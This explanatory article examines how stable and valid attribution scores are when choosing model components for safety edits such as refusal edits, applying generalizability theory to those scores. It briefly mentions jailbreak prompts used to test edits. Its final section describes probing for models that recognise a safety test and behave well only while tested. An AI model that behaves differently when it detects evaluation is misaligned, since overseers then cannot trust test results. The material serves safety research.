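# How reliable are the attribution scores used to pick model components for safety edits?

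## How attribution scores choose what to edit

An attribution score estimates how much one part of a neural network contributes to something the network does. Researchers score thousands or millions of parts at once, rank them, and treat the highest-ranked parts as the source of the behaviour. One use of the ranking is to choose parts for a safety edit, which changes a small set of parts and is meant to add, strengthen or remove a safety-relevant behaviour, such as refusing to help plan a crime. The edit leaves the rest of the model unchanged and produces an ordinary model file that runs at normal speed.

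The edit depends on how the attribution scores rank the model's components, and that ranking comes from one batch of prompts and one set of method choices. An equally suitable batch might have ranked other components highest. Whether this happens, and whether it makes the edit worse, are empirical questions.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the running total, known as the residual stream, as

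$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector and the two terms are what the attention block and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) of layer $k$ add. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can delete or replace one term and watch what happens to the output. This makes it reasonable to score parts one by one.

A component is any part of a model that researchers can score and edit separately. Attention heads, several to a layer, move information between token positions. The MLP processes each position separately through a wide hidden layer. The units of that layer are called neurons, and each one writes to the residual stream through its own column of the down-projection matrix. Edges connect one component's output to a later component's input. Weight rows are a finer unit, found in both attention blocks and MLPs. *Faithfulness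 to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight row as the row of a weight matrix that produces one output number, so setting the row to zero silences that number. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 of these rows, while GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLPs.

Eswar and colleagues use "neuron" for a weight row in any linear layer, including those in attention. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a hidden unit of the MLP. A claim about "the top 1% of neurons" therefore means different things in the two papers.

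### One edit, from prompts to test

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, followed the usual steps to build an edit meant to make a model refuse one category of request, such as crime planning, and keep answering everything else. They paired harmless instructions with harmful ones of the same form, such as a request for three adjectives that describe a day with a request for three words for plotting a heist. Comparing the model's computation on the two should cancel out what they have in common and leave the part that concerns harm and refusal.

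Next they needed one number for the model's leaning towards refusal. They collected the model's next-token probabilities after stock refusal openings and averaged them into a reference distribution $p_{\text{refuse}}$, did the same with compliant openings to get $p_{\text{comply}}$, and defined

$$J(x) = \text{KL}(p_{\text{refuse}} \,\|\, p_x) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{comply}} \,\|\, p_x).$$

Here $p_x$ is the model's distribution over the first token of its answer to prompt $x$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. In the paper, a larger $J$ means a stronger tendency to refuse, but the printed formula has the opposite sign, since its first term shrinks as $p_x$ gets closer to refusal. This error does not affect the ranking, because the next step discards the sign.

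That step gives each component $u$ a score $a_{u,i}$ on every pair $i$ (by a gradient method explained below) and averages the absolute values over the $n$ pairs:

$$\bar a_u = \frac{|a_{u,1}| + |a_{u,2}| + \dots + |a_{u,n}|}{n}.$$

The components were channels of the MLP output projections, and each harm category had 700 training examples. Because the score averages absolute values, a component that pushes towards refusal on half the pairs and away from it on the other half still scores high.

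A selector is a scoring method plus a rule that turns the scores into a set of components. Here the rule is to keep the top fraction. The paper's main text describes taking that fraction within each layer, but its appendix describes taking it across the whole model, at 15% in every case but one. These are different selectors even with identical scores, because selecting across the whole model allows a few layers to supply most of the chosen components.

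To make the edit, Kasliwal and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, updating only the selected weights. They subtracted the second copy's weights from the first's, scaled the difference, and added it to the original model. The edit changed less than 5% of the parameters.

The test used 500 held-out harmful prompts per category and 500 harmless ones. For the crime category on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 25.4% to 80.4%, and refusal of harmless ones (over-refusal) rose from 0.6% to 1.8%. But scores for general ability fell, from 61.7 to 55.7 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and from 77.4 to 75.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

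Kasliwal and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on the lowest-ranked components. For the same model and category, the edited model refused more harmful prompts than it did after the top-ranked edit, 91.2%, but it also refused 23.8% of harmless ones. On legal advice, the bottom-ranked edit barely worked, with 7.6% refusal against 27.8% for the top-ranked one. The ranking clearly carried information, but less about where an edit can add refusal than about where it can do so without affecting harmless prompts. They used a single random seed, so there is no second ranking to compare with the first.

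### The scores and what they approximate

The most direct score is activation patching: replace a component's activation (the value it computes on a given prompt), run the model, and see how much the output changes. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, for a set of components $S$ and a prompt $x$,

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a number read off the output (a quantity like $J$ would do) and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation. The replacement usually comes from a contrasting prompt; some researchers use zero or an average instead. Zero is risky, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out, because it can lie outside the range the model normally works in and break the model even when the component is unimportant.

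Patching measures the exact effect of the replacement it makes, but not necessarily the effect of an edit, which may alter thousands of components together or retrain them instead of replacing their output. Patching also takes a lot of compute because it needs one forward pass (one run of the model) per component per prompt. Scoring every weight row of LLaMA-3.1-8B on 700 prompts would take close to a billion runs.

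Gradient methods avoid this by estimating all the effects together. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass through the model yields the gradients for every component. If a neuron has activation $a$, setting it to zero moves it by $-a$, so the output should change by about $-a$ times the gradient. Lazaridis and colleagues, who wanted to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly, scored neuron $n$ as

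$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\, \frac{\partial \log p(t \mid x_{\le p})}{\partial a_n(p)},$$

summed over token positions $p$, with $t$ the token that continues the loop. A positive score predicts that removing the neuron would make the loop more likely, so the neuron works against looping. This is gradient times activation, and for one prompt it costs a forward and a backward pass.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges and to replacement by a contrasting prompt. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, Hanna and colleagues give the score as

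$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original prompt $s$ and on the contrasting one, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every edge in the model.

The gradient-based estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which is sometimes false. Suppose the loss depends on one activation $z$ as $\max(0, 1-z)$, with $z = 2$ on the original prompt and $z' = 0$ on the contrasting one. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $z = 2$ is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

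Integrated gradients (IG) deals with flat spots by averaging the gradient at $m$ points on the way from one prompt to the other. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP into EAP-IG, the method that Kasliwal and colleagues later used:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

The $z$ and $z'$ inside the loss are the input embeddings of the two prompts, which the method blends in steps. In the toy case, where we step the single activation directly, five points give an estimate of 0.8 and three points give 0.67, against a true effect of 1. More steps improve the estimate but require proportionally more gradient computation. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, Kasliwal and colleagues used three, and Eswar and colleagues used sixteen for their own IG scores. Across six small language tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG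 scores correlated with true patching effects at above 0.8, and plain EAP scores correlated less well on every task.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a different idea. It takes the output number and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, in shares. In the basic rule, unit $i$ receives from each unit $j$ above it a share in proportion to what it fed in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

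where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$. The shares add up to the original total, apart from a small constant that implementations add to keep the denominator away from zero. Eswar and colleagues used AttnLRP, a variant with rules for attention, which needs one backward-like pass. LRP divides up credit for the output as it stands, which is not quite the same as predicting what would happen if a unit were gone.

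Scores based on size take the least compute. Weight magnitude is the mean of $|W_{ij}|$ along row $i$ and needs no data. Mean activation is the average of $|h_i|$ over some text. Wanda, a score from work on shrinking models, combines weight size and input size as $\sum_j |W_{ij}| \cdot \text{RMS}(X_j)$, where $\text{RMS}(X_j)$ is the typical size of input $j$. Mean activation and Wanda need only forward passes. None of these formulas includes refusal or any other target, so each approximates a component's importance only on the assumption that larger values indicate greater importance.

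Some edits bring a score of their own. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, first compute a steering vector $v_i$ for each block, the difference between its average output when the model shows the wanted behaviour and when it does not. They score each attention head and MLP neuron by

$$g_i = \cos(v_i, W_i\mu_i),$$

the alignment between that vector and what the component writes on an average input $\mu_i$. Components with $|g_i|$ below a threshold stay untouched, and the others receive an edit that grows with the distance above it. On two chat models under jailbreak attacks (prompts built to defeat refusal), the edit beat the best method that adds steering vectors at run time by 17.2% on safety, at matched performance on unrelated tasks. The gradual threshold ought to make the edit more forgiving than a top-k cut. A borderline component gets almost no edit either way, whereas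 a top-k cut gives it everything or nothing.

### A steady ranking and a correct one

An attribution score is reliable to the degree that it ranks components in the same order when someone repeats the measurement under equally acceptable conditions, such as with another batch of prompts. It is valid to the degree that it measures the real effect of changing a component, which is what people use it for here. Barez and colleagues call these two properties "stability" and "attribution faithfulness".

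| Neuron | Fall in refusal when zeroed | Rank by mean activation, batch 1 / batch 2 | Rank by gradient score, batch 1 / batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 points | 4 / 4 | 2 / 1 |
| B | 20 points | 3 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| C | 10 points | 2 / 2 | 3 / 4 |
| D | none | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 |

Mean activation is perfectly reliable in this example, but it ranks the useless neuron first both times. The gradient score varies between batches, but picking the top-scoring neuron would still select A or B. Real selectors can also be reliable without being valid. Eswar and colleagues found that some of their most stable scores were among the least valid. Instability still matters, because if two batches give different answers, at least one is wrong. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, can be used to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from prompts, seeds or other conditions.

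### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Spearman correlation compares whole rankings. With $n$ components, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of component $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the table, mean activation has a correlation of 1 between batches and −1 with the true effects. The gradient score has a correlation of 0.6 between batches and 0.8 with the true effects in each batch.

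An edit uses only the top-ranked components, though, while Spearman correlation gives every component equal weight. Hanna and colleagues ran into this problem with a related measure, Kendall correlation. Over all edges, the EAP ranking agreed better with true patching than the EAP-IG ranking did, although EAP-IG found subnetworks that reproduced the model's behaviour as well or better. Most edges hardly matter, but their order dominated the correlation. Among roughly the top 50 edges, EAP-IG agreed better with true patching.

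The Jaccard index looks only at the selected sets. It divides the number of components in both sets by the number in either:

$$\text{Jaccard}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Some papers call the Jaccard index intersection over union, or IoU. It can be lower than the overlap suggests, since two equally long lists that share half their members score one third. It also depends on how many top-ranked components each set includes. In the four-neuron example, the gradient score's top-1 sets from the two batches have a Jaccard index of 0, and its top-2 sets have an index of 1.

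A high overlap index does not establish validity either. Hanna and colleagues compared the subnetworks GPT-2 small uses for two tasks, naming the country a capital belongs to and naming the category a word belongs to. The subnetworks' heads and MLPs had an overlap of 0.58. The category subnetwork recovered 61% of the performance on the capitals task, while the capitals subnetwork recovered only 20% on the category task. The results differed despite the shared overlap value because performance depends on which components the subnetworks have in common.

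To read a low index, one needs to know what chance would give. Take $N$ components and draw two sets at random, each holding a fraction $k$ of them. A given component lands in both sets with probability $k^2$, so the expected intersection is $k^2N$. The union is the two set sizes less the intersection, $2kN - k^2N$. Dividing gives

$$\frac{k^2N}{2kN - k^2N} = \frac{k}{2-k}.$$

The formula divides one average by another, which with many components is nearly the same as averaging the ratio itself. It gives 0.005 at $k = 1\%$, 0.08 at 15%, and 0.18 at 30%. Eswar and colleagues measured the 1% case by comparing the top rows chosen by LRP with a random selection, and got 0.5%, matching the formula. An index of 0.05 is therefore ten times the chance level for a top-1% list but below the chance level for a top-15% list.

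The formula assumes that every component is equally likely to be selected, but real selection methods favor some components over others. If two methods both draw their top 1% from the same tenth of the network but otherwise choose independently, each picks 10% of the components in that tenth, and the overlap expected by chance rises to 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. A fairer baseline uses random sets with the same number of components from each layer as the real selection.

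## Generalizability theory applied to component scores

When two batches of prompts produce different rankings of components, Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index measure how much the rankings disagree but not why. The cause could be the prompts, the random seed or, in an image generator, the denoising step at which the scores were computed. The remedy depends on the cause, since adding prompts will not stabilize a ranking that changes with the denoising step. Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem for over a century, with pupils in place of components, and their mathematics applies here almost unchanged.

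### One kind of error

Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus an error $E$:

$$X = T + E.$$

Lee and Harris (2025) explain in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that the true score is the average of the observed scores over infinitely many repetitions of the measurement. For a component, that means its average attribution score over infinitely many batches of suitable prompts. A true score can still be invalid, for example when a gradient method misses the same flat spot in every batch.

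If the errors average zero and have no relation to the true scores, the two variances add up to the observed variance. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2(T)}{\sigma^2(T)+\sigma^2(E)}.$$

This is also the correlation to expect between two independent rounds of scoring. Averaging $n$ rounds leaves the true-score variance as it was and divides the error variance by $n$. Rearranging gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

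$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}.$$

If one batch of prompts has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two batches has 0.67 and the average of nine has 0.9. The returns diminish quickly. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, calculates that raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more measurements, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

The classical model's weakness is its single error term. Ten prompts at one timestep and one prompt at ten timesteps both count as ten measurements, so the formula predicts the same gain in reliability from either.

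### Several kinds of error

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in full in a 1972 book, splits measurement error by source. Its terms come from testing. The object of measurement is the thing being ranked, which is usually a person, though Brennan points out that it need not be, and here it is the model component. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the prompt. The universe score, which replaces the true score, is the average score a component would get over all the conditions the researcher considers acceptable.

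With a single facet the calculation fits in a small table. These scores are invented.

| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Analysis of variance works from two quantities. The mean square for components is the variance of their means multiplied by the number of prompts, $4 \times 2 = 8$. The mean square for the interaction measures what is left after removing the component and prompt averages. Both prompts average 6, so what is left is +1 and −1 for A, −1 and +1 for B, and nothing for C. The squares sum to 4, and dividing by $(3-1)(2-1) = 2$ degrees of freedom gives 2. The variance estimates follow:

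$$\hat\sigma^2_{cp} = MS_{cp} = 2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_c = \frac{MS_c - MS_{cp}}{n_p} = \frac{8-2}{2} = 3.$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the reliability of a score from one prompt:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_{cp}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6.$$

Averaging the scores from both prompts halves the interaction variance and gives a generalizability coefficient of $3/(3+1) = 0.75$. The Spearman–Brown formula also gives 0.75, because with one facet there is only one kind of error for averaging to reduce.

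A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, needs three facets. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over a series of timesteps, so a component's score can depend on the prompt $p$, on the seed $s$ that sets the starting noise, and on the timestep $t$. In a crossed design, researchers score every component under every combination of the three. The score of component $c$ is then

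$$X_{cpst} = \mu + \nu_c + \nu_p + \nu_s + \nu_t + \nu_{cp} + \nu_{cs} + \nu_{ct} + \dots + \nu_{cpst},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and each $\nu$ is an effect with its own variance. There are fifteen: four for single letters, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four letters together.

Only effects that include $c$ can change the ranking. A prompt effect, $\nu_p$, shifts every component's score by the same amount on a given prompt, so the order stays the same. A component-by-prompt interaction, $\nu_{cp}$, can change the order because some components matter more for that prompt and others less. The last term, $\nu_{cpst}$, is the residual. In educational data it mixes the four-way interaction with chance. For attribution scores it should be nearly all interaction, since rerunning a component with the same prompt, seed and timestep gives the same score apart from small numerical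 differences.

A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates these variances from a crossed set of scores. A decision study, or D-study, then predicts how reliable an average over $n_p$ prompts, $n_s$ seeds and $n_t$ timesteps would be. Its error variance for the ordering is

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{cp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cs}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ct}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cps}}{n_pn_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cpt}}{n_pn_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cst}}{n_sn_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cpst}}{n_pn_sn_t}.$$

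The error variance for the level of a score, $\sigma^2(\Delta)$, adds the seven effects without $c$, each divided by its own number of conditions. The two coefficients are

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2(\delta)}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2(\Delta)}.$$

The generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, applies to a rule that selects the top 15% of components, because that rule uses only the order of their scores. Steer2Edit, the method of Sun and colleagues, edits every component whose score exceeds a set threshold. Raising all the scores together would add components to that edit, so the dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, is the right one for it.

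Attribution suits this kind of study because one backward pass scores every component, leaving no gaps in the data. *GeneralizIT* (Smith, Kline and Kline, 2024) describes a Python package that does the calculations for crossed designs, provided the data are balanced and complete.

### An invented example

Suppose a G-study of a diffusion model gave these variances, which are made up for illustration:

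- component: 4
- component × prompt: 8
- component × seed: 1
- component × timestep: 3
- residual: 16
- all other interactions: 0

A score from one prompt, one seed and one timestep has an error variance of $8+1+3+16 = 28$, so $E\rho^2 = 4/(4+28) = 0.125$. Averaging over 32 prompts and 4 seeds at one timestep reduces the error to

$$\frac{8}{32} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{1} + \frac{16}{32 \times 4 \times 1} = 0.25 + 0.25 + 3 + 0.125 = 3.625,$$

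and $E\rho^2$ rises to $4/7.625 = 0.52$. Nearly all the remaining error is the 3 from the timestep, which no number of prompts can reduce.

| Prompts | Seeds | Timesteps | Scores per component | Error variance | $E\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 + 1 + 3 + 16 = 28 | 0.125 |
| 32 | 4 | 1 | 128 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 3 + 0.125 = 3.625 | 0.52 |
| unlimited | 4 | 1 | unlimited | 0 + 0.25 + 3 + 0 = 3.25 | 0.55 |
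| 16 | 2 | 4 | 128 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 = 1.875 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 4 | 10 | 1,280 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.0125 = 0.8125 | 0.83 |

Prompts account for more of the variance in a single score than timesteps do (8 versus 3), but with 32 prompts, timesteps become the main limit on reliability. Spreading the same 128 scores over 16 prompts, 2 seeds and 4 timesteps gives a reliability of 0.68, which is higher than unlimited prompts would give at one timestep.

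The Spearman–Brown formula would greatly overestimate reliability here. With a starting coefficient of 0.125 and 128 times as many measurements, the formula gives $16/16.875 = 0.95$, whereas the design with one timestep achieves 0.52. Brennan shows the same failure on real data from a Californian science assessment. Five tasks and one rater gave a coefficient of 0.70, and adding a second rater raised it only to 0.72, although the formula predicts 0.82 from doubling the measurements. The pupils differed in which tasks they did well, and a second rater scoring the same five tasks could not average out that variation.

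$\Phi$ falls below $E\rho^2$ when there is a timestep effect, meaning that all components score higher at some timesteps than at others. If this effect has a variance of 5, then for 32 prompts, 4 seeds and 10 timesteps, $E\rho^2$ stays at 0.83, while $\Phi$ is $4/(4+0.8125+0.5) = 0.75$. With one timestep, $\Phi$ is $4/12.625 = 0.32$. A fixed threshold would select many more components at some timesteps than at others, even if their ranking hardly changed.

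### Which conditions count as error

A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for others that could have been used instead, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. The researcher decides which it is, and this choice can change the generalizability coefficient more than a large amount of extra data would.

In the design with 32 prompts, 4 seeds and one timestep, a researcher might treat the timestep as fixed. The component-by-timestep variance then counts as universe-score variance instead of error, because the researcher wants to know how much each component matters at that timestep. The universe-score variance becomes $4+3 = 7$, the error falls to 0.625, and the coefficient rises from 0.52 to $7/7.625 = 0.92$ on the same scores. The higher figure would be right for an intervention that acts only at that timestep. But a diffusion model normally uses the same weights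 at every timestep, so a weight edit acts at all of them, and 0.52 is the relevant figure. If the model always runs 50 timesteps and the scores average over all 50, fixing the facet is harmless because there are no other timesteps to generalize to.

A split-half check scores the components on two halves of the prompts and correlates the results, implicitly holding everything else constant. In the example, with the seeds and timestep held constant, this check would give 0.95 after the Spearman–Brown correction. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes the same point with simulated data on language models that grade learners' writing. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the coefficient for generalizing to other prompts and models was 0.74.

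The training seed, which sets a model's initial weights or the order of its training data, needs separate treatment from the seeds used in scoring. Someone who edits one finished checkpoint does not need the scores a retrained model would have produced. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, argues similarly that a deployed automated essay grader is one frozen result of training, so randomness in training is uncertainty about the development process rather than measurement error. But a claim that a selection method finds the refusal neurons in models of a certain kind generalizes over training runs, so the training seed becomes a random facet.

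*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports experiments that trained a controller on top of frozen attention heads from the language model Gemma 4 31B. In the original run, disabling one head did 3.2 times as much damage as disabling a control head. Over five training seeds, the ratio ranged from 1.17 to 3.20 and averaged 1.82. The 3.2 measured on the original controller is therefore a poor estimate for controllers in general.

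This experiment could compare heads across seeds because the heads were frozen. In two networks trained from scratch, neuron 512 of layer 10 may do different jobs, so there is no reason to average its scores across them. Retraining can be a crossed facet for components only if something, such as a shared starting checkpoint, makes them correspond across models. Input features don't have this problem because they are the same for every model. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compares the top 20% of input features across models fine-tuned with different seeds.

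Deciding which prompts are acceptable also takes judgement. Kishore warns that a paraphrase that adds a new grading criterion is a different instrument, and that near-identical paraphrases hide real variation. For a refusal edit, requests about burglary and fraud might both belong to a universe of crime-planning prompts. Adding requests for legal advice would create interaction variance, but much of it would reflect a second behaviour rather than unreliable measurement of the first.

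### Difficulties with component scores

The definitions do not require a normal distribution, as Brennan notes, but variances are averages of squares, so a few extreme scores can supply most of the total. Suppose one component scores 1, 1, 1 and 97 on four prompts, and another scores 20 on all of them. The first has the higher mean, 25 against 20, only because of one prompt. Taking logarithms before averaging would rank the second component first and would probably raise the coefficient, but the selector does not use that ranking. Lee and Harris recommend reporting reliability on the scale that people use to make decisions, because a nonlinear change of scale can give markedly different results. For components, this means analysing the scores that the selector averages. Resampling the prompts with replacement (a bootstrap) shows how much the coefficient depends on a few of them.

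Reliability also depends on whether the scores are signed. With signed scores, a component whose effect changes direction from prompt to prompt has a universe score near zero and a large interaction with the prompt. With absolute scores, which Kasliwal and colleagues use, it may look very reliable. For example, if its signed scores are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10, their absolute values average about 8 over many prompts, which ranks it above a component that steadily contributes 5. Neither version is wrong, but a high coefficient for absolute scores does not show that the component's effect has a consistent direction.

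Including the many components that do almost nothing can raise the coefficient without making the ranking of the active components any steadier. For example, a set of active components with an average score of 5, a universe-score variance of 4 and an error variance of 4 has $E\rho^2 = 0.5$. Adding an equal number of inactive components that always score 0 lowers the average error variance to 2. It also raises the universe-score variance to 8.25, of which 2 comes from differences among the active components and 6.25 from the gap between the two groups. The coefficient rises to $8.25/10.25 = 0.80$.

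The generalizability coefficient depends partly on how much the measured objects differ from one another. In a study of the brands that language models recommend, *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that, with five runs per question, the coefficient was 0.96 for 250 distinct questions and 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) for five versions of a single question. A coefficient calculated for all the components of a model therefore does not apply to the few thousand that are serious candidates for an edit.

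One could run the G-study on those candidates alone, but it is safer to estimate the variances on a different batch of prompts from the one used to choose them. Components at the top of a list tend to have errors that raised their scores, and Lee and Harris note that the assumption of zero average error fails in a group chosen by its observed scores.

Most studies can include only a few levels of each facet. In Kishore's simulated data, with three models, the variance of the models' overall severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the interaction between responses and models was much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191, because 120 responses contributed to it. A study of a million components would produce even narrower intervals, but they would be hard to believe because they assume that components react to a new timestep independently of one another, which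 neurons in the same layer probably do not. If the three timesteps in a study happen to be alike, the estimated interaction will be too small however many components the study includes. Resampling whole timesteps instead of components is more realistic, but three timesteps give few distinct resamples.

The coefficient is also hard to estimate precisely when few objects are measured. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed five models with four scaffolds (the software around a model) and four benchmarks. Its coefficient was 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the measurement could be useless or very good.

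Variance estimates can also be negative, since they are calculated from differences between mean squares. With $MS_c = 20$, $MS_{cp} = 24$ and four prompts, the component variance is $(20-24)/4 = -1$. This tends to happen when the true variance is small or there is little data. Researchers usually set the estimate to zero, as Gui does. This is mathematically sensible, but it makes an uncertain estimate look exact. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) instead uses a Bayesian method that draws many plausible sets of variances and calculates the coefficients for each set, which gives a range of values.

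### Reliability at the cut

For an edit, only the selected set of components needs to be stable, and $E\rho^2$ can be a poor measure of that stability. In the earlier design with 32 prompts, 4 seeds and one timestep, the universe-score variance was 4, the error variance was 3.625 and $E\rho^2$ was 0.52. Two very different models could produce those values.

In the first model, 1% of components have a universe score of 20 and the rest have 0, which gives a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 20^2 = 3.96$, or about 4. The gap of 20 is more than ten times the error's standard deviation of 1.9, so with roughly normal errors every repetition would select almost the same top 1%. In the second model, the universe scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 4, so no clear gap separates the top 1% from the components below it. If the errors are also normal, two repetitions with new prompts,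 seeds and timesteps would share only about 14% of their selections, a Jaccard index of 0.08.

Generalizability theory has a coefficient for decisions at a cut. Brennan gives dependability at a cut score $\lambda$ as

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_c + (\mu-\lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_c + (\mu-\lambda)^2 + \sigma^2(\Delta)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score. The further the cut lies from the mean, the higher the coefficient, because most objects then fall clearly on one side. That makes sense for an exam that nearly everyone passes, but it is a drawback for a selector that picks one component in a hundred. A top-k rule has no fixed cut score, but the score of the last component selected can stand in for one. In the second model above, that is about 6.4 with a mean of zero. If no effects shift all the scores together, then

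$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{4+41.2}{4+41.2+3.625} = 0.93.$$

So the coefficient is 0.93 even though the lists share only one component in seven. It is high because of the 99% of components that were never likely to be selected.

The plain rate of agreement has the same defect. In this model, the two repetitions would give 98.3% of components the same label (selected or not), but two random lists would agree on 98.0%. Cohen's kappa, which Brennan derives within the same framework, rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Here it is 0.13, close to the Jaccard index. When few components are selected, it is therefore sensible to use the variance components to plan how many prompts, seeds and timesteps to score, and to measure the overlap of the selected sets directly, on repetitions that redraw every random facet.

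### Studies of component scores so far

No published G-study appears to use network components as its objects of measurement. G-studies of AI systems have measured other things. For example, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, took whole models as the objects, and *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) examined how models rank outcomes by preference. Only single-facet studies exist for components.

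*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures how much the selected edges depend on the sample of prompts, with everything else fixed. For models that judge text, it randomly splits the prompt pairs in half, scores the edges separately on each half, and computes the Jaccard index between the two sets of top 100 edges, repeating this for ten splits. In Gemma-3-12B, the edges selected for open-ended judging tasks were stable between halves, but the subnetworks they formed had faithfulness near zero, meaning that they hardly reproduced the model's behaviour.

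Measurements of an edit's real effect are also noisy, which matters for anyone using them to validate a score. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) edited one attention head at a time, removing the part of its output parallel to the head's own value vector for that token. They recorded the change in the model's loss on two sets of 64 documents. The heads' effects correlated between the two sets at 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. Documents are the only facet here, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average over all 128 documents as about 0.89, 0.59 and 0.69.

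Basavaraj and Kumar also calculated a structural score for each head, the cosine between its output and its value vector, which correlated at above 0.99 between the two sets in all three models. Classical test theory shows how far noise alone can lower the correlation between such a score and the effects it should predict:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{effect}}}.$$

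With the half-sample figures for Pythia-160M, the square root is 0.65, so even a perfect score would correlate at only 0.65 with effects measured on 64 documents. The structural score's observed correlation, using the averages over both sets, was 0.15 in Pythia-160M, 0.46 in GPT-2 and −0.03 in Pythia-410M. Noise alone does not explain the Pythia-410M result, because dividing a correlation near zero by 0.73 still leaves it near zero. The score ranked that model's heads in nearly the same order every time, but the order was almost unrelated to the edit's effects.

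## Two variance studies of directions and features

Two studies from 2026 split the variance of quantities closely related to component scores. Noël studied directions in a model's activations that researchers read as signs that the model recognises a test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied scores that rate how well a short description fits a learned feature of a model. Researchers use both directions and features to help decide what to edit. Steer2Edit, for instance, scores each component by its alignment with a direction.

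### A direction and the prompts behind it

A model that recognises a safety test could behave well only while the test lasts. To look for this recognition, researchers run the model on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. They average each group's activations at a given layer and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. Then they project the activations of new texts onto this direction and measure how well it separates test texts from ordinary ones, usually with AUROC. This is the probability that a random text from one group scores above a random text from the other, so 0.5 means no separation.

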